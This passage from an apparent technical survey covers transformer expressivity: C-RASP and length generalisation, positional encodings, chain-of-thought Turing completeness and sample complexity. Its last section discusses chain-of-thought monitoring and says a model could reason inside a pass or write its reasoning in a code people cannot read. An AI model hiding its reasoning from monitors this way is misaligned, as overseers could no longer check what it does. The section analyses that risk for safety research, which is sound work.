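C-RASP beats star-free by three tasks in length generalisation, but by only one in each of the other two tests. A separate theory gives some reason to expect C-RASP to do well at predicting length generalisation. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied an idealised learner instead of gradient descent. For each length n, the learner chooses a transformer with room for n tokens that

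- matches the target function on every input of length up to n/2, and
- has almost the lowest complexity score of all such transformers.

The complexity score adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, and the ranks and sizes of the weight matrices. It also penalises attention that links distant tokens based only on their positions. Without this penalty, a transformer could behave well at all the lengths it has seen but attend to the wrong places in longer inputs.

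Huang and colleagues proved that if a C-RASP program computes the target, then once n is large enough, every transformer this learner chooses is correct on all inputs up to length n. The program sets an upper bound on the complexity score, and only finitely many different algorithms score within that bound. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs include all of these lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

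The theorem covers two versions of C-RASP. The base version, used in the seven-theory comparison, corresponds to transformers without positional encodings. The extended version can also refer to nearby positions and to repeating patterns such as every second position, and it corresponds to transformers that learn a vector for each position.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths from 101 to 150. They found extended C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark and proved that none exist for the other four. The transformers generalised on the languages with a program and failed on those without. One of the four is a very simple language, consisting of the strings whose last symbol other than e is b. Recognising it requires finding the most recent symbol other than e at any distance, so C-RASP's difficulty with such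 lookups does seem to matter when the distance is not short. The pattern was the same on eight algorithmic tasks. For example, transformers could copy long strings only if no symbol repeated.

The model settings in these experiments were chosen partly by performance on lengths up to 100, which extend beyond the training range. The theorem also assumes that the learner sees the answer to every short input and finds a nearly optimal transformer. It does not give the length at which generalisation begins. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length for every C-RASP program, even for programs with two layers. For fixed-precision transformers such a length is computable, but in the worst case it grows exponentially. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) shows that the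 required length becomes polynomial if strings are measured after compressing their repeated parts, and still calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation known.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, included the number of training examples as well. For a fixed-precision transformer without positional encodings, they bound the error on long strings by

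error ≤ constant / (N × a(K))

Here N is the number of random training strings, K is their maximum length, and a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, where s is the number of symbols. C is a length such that if the learned transformer differs from the target at all, it differs on some string no longer than C. With two symbols and C = 15, a(15) is 1/32,768 and a(30) is about 0.57. Raising K from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of strings needed for the same guarantee by a factor of about 19,000. Raising K further can reduce that number by less than a factor of two.

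Henry and colleagues found the same advantage in trained transformers, where a few long strings could work better than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. However, the proof concerns idealised learners, including one that draws random weights until they fit the data, and the values of C it guarantees can be extremely large for models of realistic size.

### The effect of positional encoding

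None of the nine positional encodings that Altabaa and colleagues tried worked on every task. Fixed sinusoidal encodings, which mark absolute positions, generalised when the model had to return the symbol at a queried position. One-hop induction needed relative encodings, which mark the distance between two positions. Only a model with no positional encoding and a special token at the start of the text succeeded on brackets with unlimited nesting, and it generalised in just one of five runs from different random initialisations.

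The choice of positional encoding can greatly affect the verdict on a theory, as the task with a single type of bracket shows. The in-distribution test always used rotary encoding, a common relative scheme, and the model failed beyond 64 pairs of brackets even when it trained on longer strings. Without positional encoding, a narrower model that trained on at most 32 pairs was correct on 256. Under C-RASP, which assumes no positional encoding, the task is easy because the counting program above solves it. This prediction is one of C-RASP's three errors in the in-distribution table, but the test on 256 pairs suggests that the theory was right about the architecture it describes.

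Bracket tasks with limited nesting are easy according to every theory that applies to them. The rotary model learned these tasks at every size, but none of the 27 configurations generalised to 256 pairs. The theories establish that suitable weights exist, but not which positional encoding, if any, leads training to them.

### Pretrained models fail on different tasks

The five pretrained models were GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.4 mini (March 2026), GPT-4o mini (July 2024), DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All were older than the strongest models available when the study appeared. Without reasoning, they succeeded at size 128 on only two of the 17 tasks: checking whether all the bits in a list were 1, and checking whether a given edge was in a graph. They failed on majority and on returning the symbol at a queried position, both of which much smaller transformers had learned.

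Small transformers and language models face different problems even when the task has the same name. A small transformer trains on thousands of examples of a single task, with one token for each symbol and a separate token for each position used in a query. A language model has to follow a description of the task, and to find position 87 it must first determine which symbol in the text is the 87th. Altabaa and colleagues also point to differences in tokenization, training data, and the effects of learning many tasks at once. They did not test these explanations separately.

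Results on the edge existence task suggest that broad training can teach a skill that training on a narrow task does not. The language models succeeded with the query placed after the list of edges, the order in which small transformers failed. Ordinary text gives a model a lot of practice at finding an earlier passage that matches the current one, whereas the small transformers received only a yes-or-no answer for each query.

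The answer format explains some of the other failures. In the bracket task, the model had to list every token that could legally come next after each prefix of the string. A string of 128 pairs requires 257 lists, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each list right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole answer right less than 8 per cent of the time.

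All seven theories describe a single pass through the network, so Altabaa and colleagues switched reasoning off. With reasoning on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128.

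## Chain of thought: Turing completeness and what can be learned

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a language model writes and then reads before it answers. It changes the expressivity results because a transformer that can write as much as it needs can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Whether a transformer can learn to do so is less settled, and two recent papers on the question seem to contradict each other.

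### How writing adds sequential steps

Within a single pass, a layer can use results only from the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take one after another, however many positions it processes in parallel. Writing a token lifts this limit, because the token enters the first layer on the next pass and all the layers can build on it.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah estimated the limit for Google's Gemma 3 models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026). They broke each network into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and counted the operations in the longest chain in one pass. At the maximum text length, the chain has at most 4,490 operations in the smallest model and 11,662 in the largest. Longer texts barely lengthen the chain, and doubling the text length adds only 20 operations in the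 largest model.

Tracking a sequence of swaps shows what the extra steps are good for. Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps two of them:

| Step | Positions swapped | Arrangement the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | B C A D E |
| 3 | 1 and 2 | C B A D E |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | C B A E D |

Each new arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap. There are 120 arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries covers every step, however long the list is.

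Without writing out intermediate steps, the model must combine all the swaps in one pass. It could merge neighbouring swaps in pairs, then merge the results the same way until one remains, which takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps. The number of rounds grows with the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. Theorists believe that tracking arbitrary rearrangements of five objects lies outside TC0, a class that contains everything a single pass can compute, so no other method would avoid this problem. But the limit concerns lists that grow without bound, and a model with dozens of layers may well have room for ten rounds.

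### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a fixed set of states and a tape of cells, each holding one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time, rewrites it and moves left or right, following a fixed table of rules. A system is Turing-complete if it can simulate any Turing machine.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in 2019 that transformers that generate text are Turing-complete. A transformer simulating a Turing machine can write a record of each step, but to work out the next step it must find the current position of the machine's head and the symbol last written there. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues explain in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) that the 2019 proof does this with average hard attention. The proof also sets the weights by hand.

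In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) list positional encodings and fractions with unlimited digits as two further assumptions. Pérez and colleagues noted that both are essential. Without either one, their transformers cannot distinguish two inputs that contain the same symbols in the same proportions.

Ahvonen and colleagues then studied the same kind of transformer with soft attention, ordinary floating-point numbers and no positional encodings. It can recognise only properties that depend on how often each symbol occurs, counted up to some fixed maximum. For example, it can check whether an input contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's. Rounding causes this limit. In one very coarse number format, 8 + 1 rounds to 8, so once a sum is large enough, adding more small terms has no effect. If such a transformer never stops writing,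 its output eventually repeats a fixed sequence of distinct tokens. Writing more text therefore doesn't help if the network cannot keep track of it.

### How much power each step buys

Later theorems relate the number of written tokens to the problems a transformer can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, obtained these results for an input of n tokens:

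| Tokens written | What the transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most TC0 |
| Order log n | Only slightly more |
| Order n | Every regular language, including the swap task |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, so a transformer can recognise one by writing the machine's state after each symbol. The results for order n tokens and for polynomially many tokens assume a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation.

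*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) measures the same trade-off with circuits. It proves that a transformer that writes T tokens can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing the gates' values one at a time. The transformer needs only a fixed number of bits for each number, but the dimension of its vectors must grow like log n, where n is the input length, to hold the gates' addresses. Its weights may also differ for each input length. All of these constructions show only that suitable weights exist.

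### Two results about learning

The two papers that appear to conflict both use the idealised learner of Huang and colleagues, which eventually generalises to longer inputs if a program in the counting language C-RASP computes the target. With a chain of thought, the program must produce the next token at each step, and the learner trains on the whole chain.

Jiang and colleagues showed that such programs can simulate a counter machine, which stores whole numbers, adds to or subtracts from them, and tests whether they are zero. Counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines. To check whether a string has an even number of 1s, the machine starts with the number of 1s and keeps subtracting 2. The transformer writes one token, say t, for each subtraction, and calculates the current value as

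value = (number of 1s in the input) − 2 × (number of t's written so far)

If the value reaches 0, the number of 1s is even. With three 1s, the values are 3, 1 and −1, so the transformer rejects the string. No C-RASP program can compute parity without the written tokens.

This method makes transformers Turing-complete for inputs in which the order of the symbols doesn't matter, including inputs that use only one letter. Jiang and colleagues proved that it does not make them Turing-complete for general inputs. It cannot recognise palindromes, for instance, because checking one requires storing the whole first half, and a fixed set of counts holds far too little information.

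They restored Turing completeness with a special relative positional encoding, which uses the binary digits of the current text length to mark a set of earlier positions. The transformer writes dummy tokens until the marked positions are the ones where a particular symbol appears in the input, and repeats this for each symbol. This encodes the input as a few large numbers, which a counter machine can process. An input of 40 symbols requires more than two trillion dummy tokens before the simulation can begin.

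*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) proves that with a fixed alphabet and standard positional encodings, the problems that this learner can generalise on all lie in TC0, even if the chain of thought is extremely long. In the proof, one person holds the input and another must produce the chain. The second person needs only a fixed set of counts from the first. For an input of 1,000 symbols and five counts, there are at most about 10¹⁵ combinations of counts, compared with about 10³⁰¹ possible strings of 1,000 bits. The number of combinations grows only polynomially with input length, so a TC0 circuit can compute the counts and look up the final answer in a stored table without producing the chain.

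The stored table may contain answers that no program could calculate, so TC0 has to mean circuits that can differ freely from one input length to the next. This also explains why the two papers agree about inputs over a one-letter alphabet, where Jiang and colleagues' transformers can recognise even some undecidable languages. There is only one such string of each length, so each circuit has to store just one answer. Being limited to this version of TC0 is therefore a weaker restriction than it sounds.

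Kraus and colleagues also found a way around the limit. They follow every input symbol with a unique "signpost" token that serves as its address, so the vocabulary grows with the input. The chain then records each change to a cell as an old value and a new one. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. There are two changes to 1 and one away from it, so the cell now holds 1. If the chain listed only the new values, the transformer would have to find the latest entry, a lookup that C-RASP cannot do. With signposts and recorded changes together, the learner can generalise on anything a Turing machine can compute, and the chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length.

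The results differ in their assumptions about the alphabet, the positional encoding and the inputs:

| Paper | Alphabet | Positional encoding | Inputs | What the learner can generalise on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed | None | Order of symbols irrelevant | Anything a Turing machine can recognise |
| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed | None | Any | Not everything (palindromes fail) |
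| Jiang and colleagues | Fixed | Special relative encoding | Any | Anything a Turing machine can recognise |
| Kraus and colleagues | Fixed | Standard | Any | Only problems in TC0 |
| Kraus and colleagues | Grows with the input | Standard | Any, with signposts | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

Wei (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, defines structural generalisation as applying a finite set of rules correctly to expressions of any depth, such as nested combinations of "and", "or" and "not". Evaluating these expressions is probably outside TC0, so Wei concludes from the negative result that a pure transformer cannot learn structural generalisation, even with a chain of thought.

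This conclusion holds only under Kraus and colleagues' assumptions, including the idealised learner and the fixed alphabet. The theorem also shows only that generalisation fails for some sufficiently demanding choice of test lengths, which it does not specify. Wei argues that the theorem explains why transformers score 40.6 per cent on a benchmark with nesting up to 12 levels deep, while systems with built-in rules score 70.8 per cent. But evaluating these expressions takes at most 12 rounds, so the theorem does not rule out learning to do it.

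### Trained models and the format of the chain

Jiang and colleagues trained transformers on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising primes, at lengths up to 100. When numbers were written as repeated letters, the models needed no positional encoding and were at least 99.7 per cent accurate at lengths up to 300. With binary numbers, models using the special encoding were 100 per cent accurate at all lengths tested. Without it, accuracy was 64 to 95 per cent at the training lengths and at most 0.4 per cent at longer ones. These results fit the theory, although Kraus and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used this encoding to train a language model.

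Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on chains of thought for inputs of up to 30 or 50 symbols, and tested them on inputs up to twice as long. On parity, an ordinary chain of thought failed to generalise to longer inputs, but one that needs only counting worked up to twice the training length. The counting chain alternates between "even" and "odd" until it has one more entry than the input has 1s, and its last entry is the answer.

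On rearrangements of five objects, signposts extended success to 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes helped further. Signposts also helped models evaluate logical formulas. These results come from the best three runs for each format, selected partly by their accuracy on longer inputs, so a typical run may do worse.

The same ideas helped existing language models with 7 to 70 billion weights. When Kraus and colleagues prompted three of them with examples that used ordinary numbers as signposts, accuracy on rearrangements and formulas generally improved, especially for longer inputs. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in code without writing any reasoning. They did much better when comments in the code showed the old and new values at each change.

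Kraus and colleagues' theorem concerns an idealised learner, but they cite a 2025 proof that gradient descent can learn to track rearrangements and generalise to longer chains. That proof also requires a growing set of identifiers for the steps.

### GPT-5 with reasoning switched on

Altabaa and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same prompts with reasoning off and with reasoning at medium effort. With reasoning, it solved most of the 17 tasks up to size 128, compared with at most two without. The exceptions were balanced brackets, binary addition, and checking whether the bits at three queried positions are all 1.

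Some of these failures may have causes other than faulty reasoning. The bracket task requires an unusually long and exact answer. On addition, between 3 and 25 per cent of responses, depending on the format, ran out of tokens and were counted as wrong. Excluding these truncated responses would raise accuracy by up to 58 percentage points at intermediate sizes, but it would not change the conclusion for any task.

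The theorems explain only part of the improvement. Deciding whether a path joins two points in a graph is probably outside TC0, so the theory predicts an advantage from extra sequential steps. But GPT-5 also needed reasoning to compute majority and to return the symbol at a given position, although small transformers had learned to do both in a single pass. On those tasks, the written text may help in a simpler way, for example by letting the model number the symbols. Altabaa and colleagues ran only GPT-5 with reasoning, so the experiment does not show how newer models compare.

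### Learning from worked steps

Intermediate text can also make a function easier to learn if the training data include that text. For example, if each training example of a subset parity on 30 bits shows the running parity after each relevant bit, then each written bit is the parity of the previous written bit and one input bit. The learner then has only 30 candidates to test at each step, instead of about a billion subsets.

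Several papers from 2026 study how many training examples such steps save in general. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) considers an unknown rule that picks the next token and is applied T times. The learner is judged only on the last token. It trains on complete chains in one setting and on only the prompts and final answers in the other.

These results depend on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which a family of functions can produce every combination of yes-or-no answers. If the family of next-token rules has a finite VC dimension, the number of complete chains needed does not grow with T. If the examples show only final answers, the number needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in T, depending on the family. Earlier work had shown that it never grows faster than linearly.

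For transformers in particular, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, found that the number of complete chains needed for a given accuracy is at most of order

L W log((T + T′) W)

where L is the number of layers, W the number of weights, T the input length and T′ the length of the chain. They also proved a nearly matching lower limit. The chain length appears here because a transformer's VC dimension itself grows with the length of text it reads, but the effect is small. For a model with a billion weights, going from a thousand tokens to a million raises the bound by only a quarter.

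Yang, Srebro and Li showed that teacher forcing, the usual way to train language models, is close to optimal by this measure. In teacher forcing, the model is trained to predict each token of the chain from the correct earlier tokens. They assume hard attention and exact arithmetic, and do not consider how long it takes to find suitable weights.

That omission matters most when the training data lacks the chains. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) proves that learning from final answers takes at most about 40M/ε times as many examples as learning from complete chains at a stricter accuracy, where M is the chain length and ε the allowed error. The learner in the proof tries every possible set of missing chains. With ten prompts and chains of 100 binary tokens, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sets, so the proof doesn't show what gradient descent could do.

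A learner can also reach the right answer through the wrong steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) therefore studies error on the chain itself. Guarantees for the chain can differ from those for the final answer.

### The argument that hard tasks require readable reasoning

Some researchers argue that sufficiently hard tasks force a model to reason in text, where people can monitor it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues base their version on theorems that limit the depth of a single pass and on unproved conjectures that some problems need more depth. The theorems do not show that the text is faithful, meaning that it truthfully describes how the model reached its answer. A model may do much of its reasoning within a pass and write the rest in a code that people cannot read. Jiang and colleagues' construction, for example, needs dummy tokens for its computation,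 but they do not help a reader understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the user of their measure to decide which parts of a computation are interpretable. They expect training on human text to keep the chain of thought readable, but warn that much more training for correct answers could make it less readable.

The argument also depends on the architecture, because a model that passes internal vectors instead of words from one step to the next can take many sequential steps without writing anything readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), from Redwood Research, finds that a related measure of unwritten sequential computation has grown slowly in recent open-weight models, but that architectures that pass vectors this way could increase it greatly.
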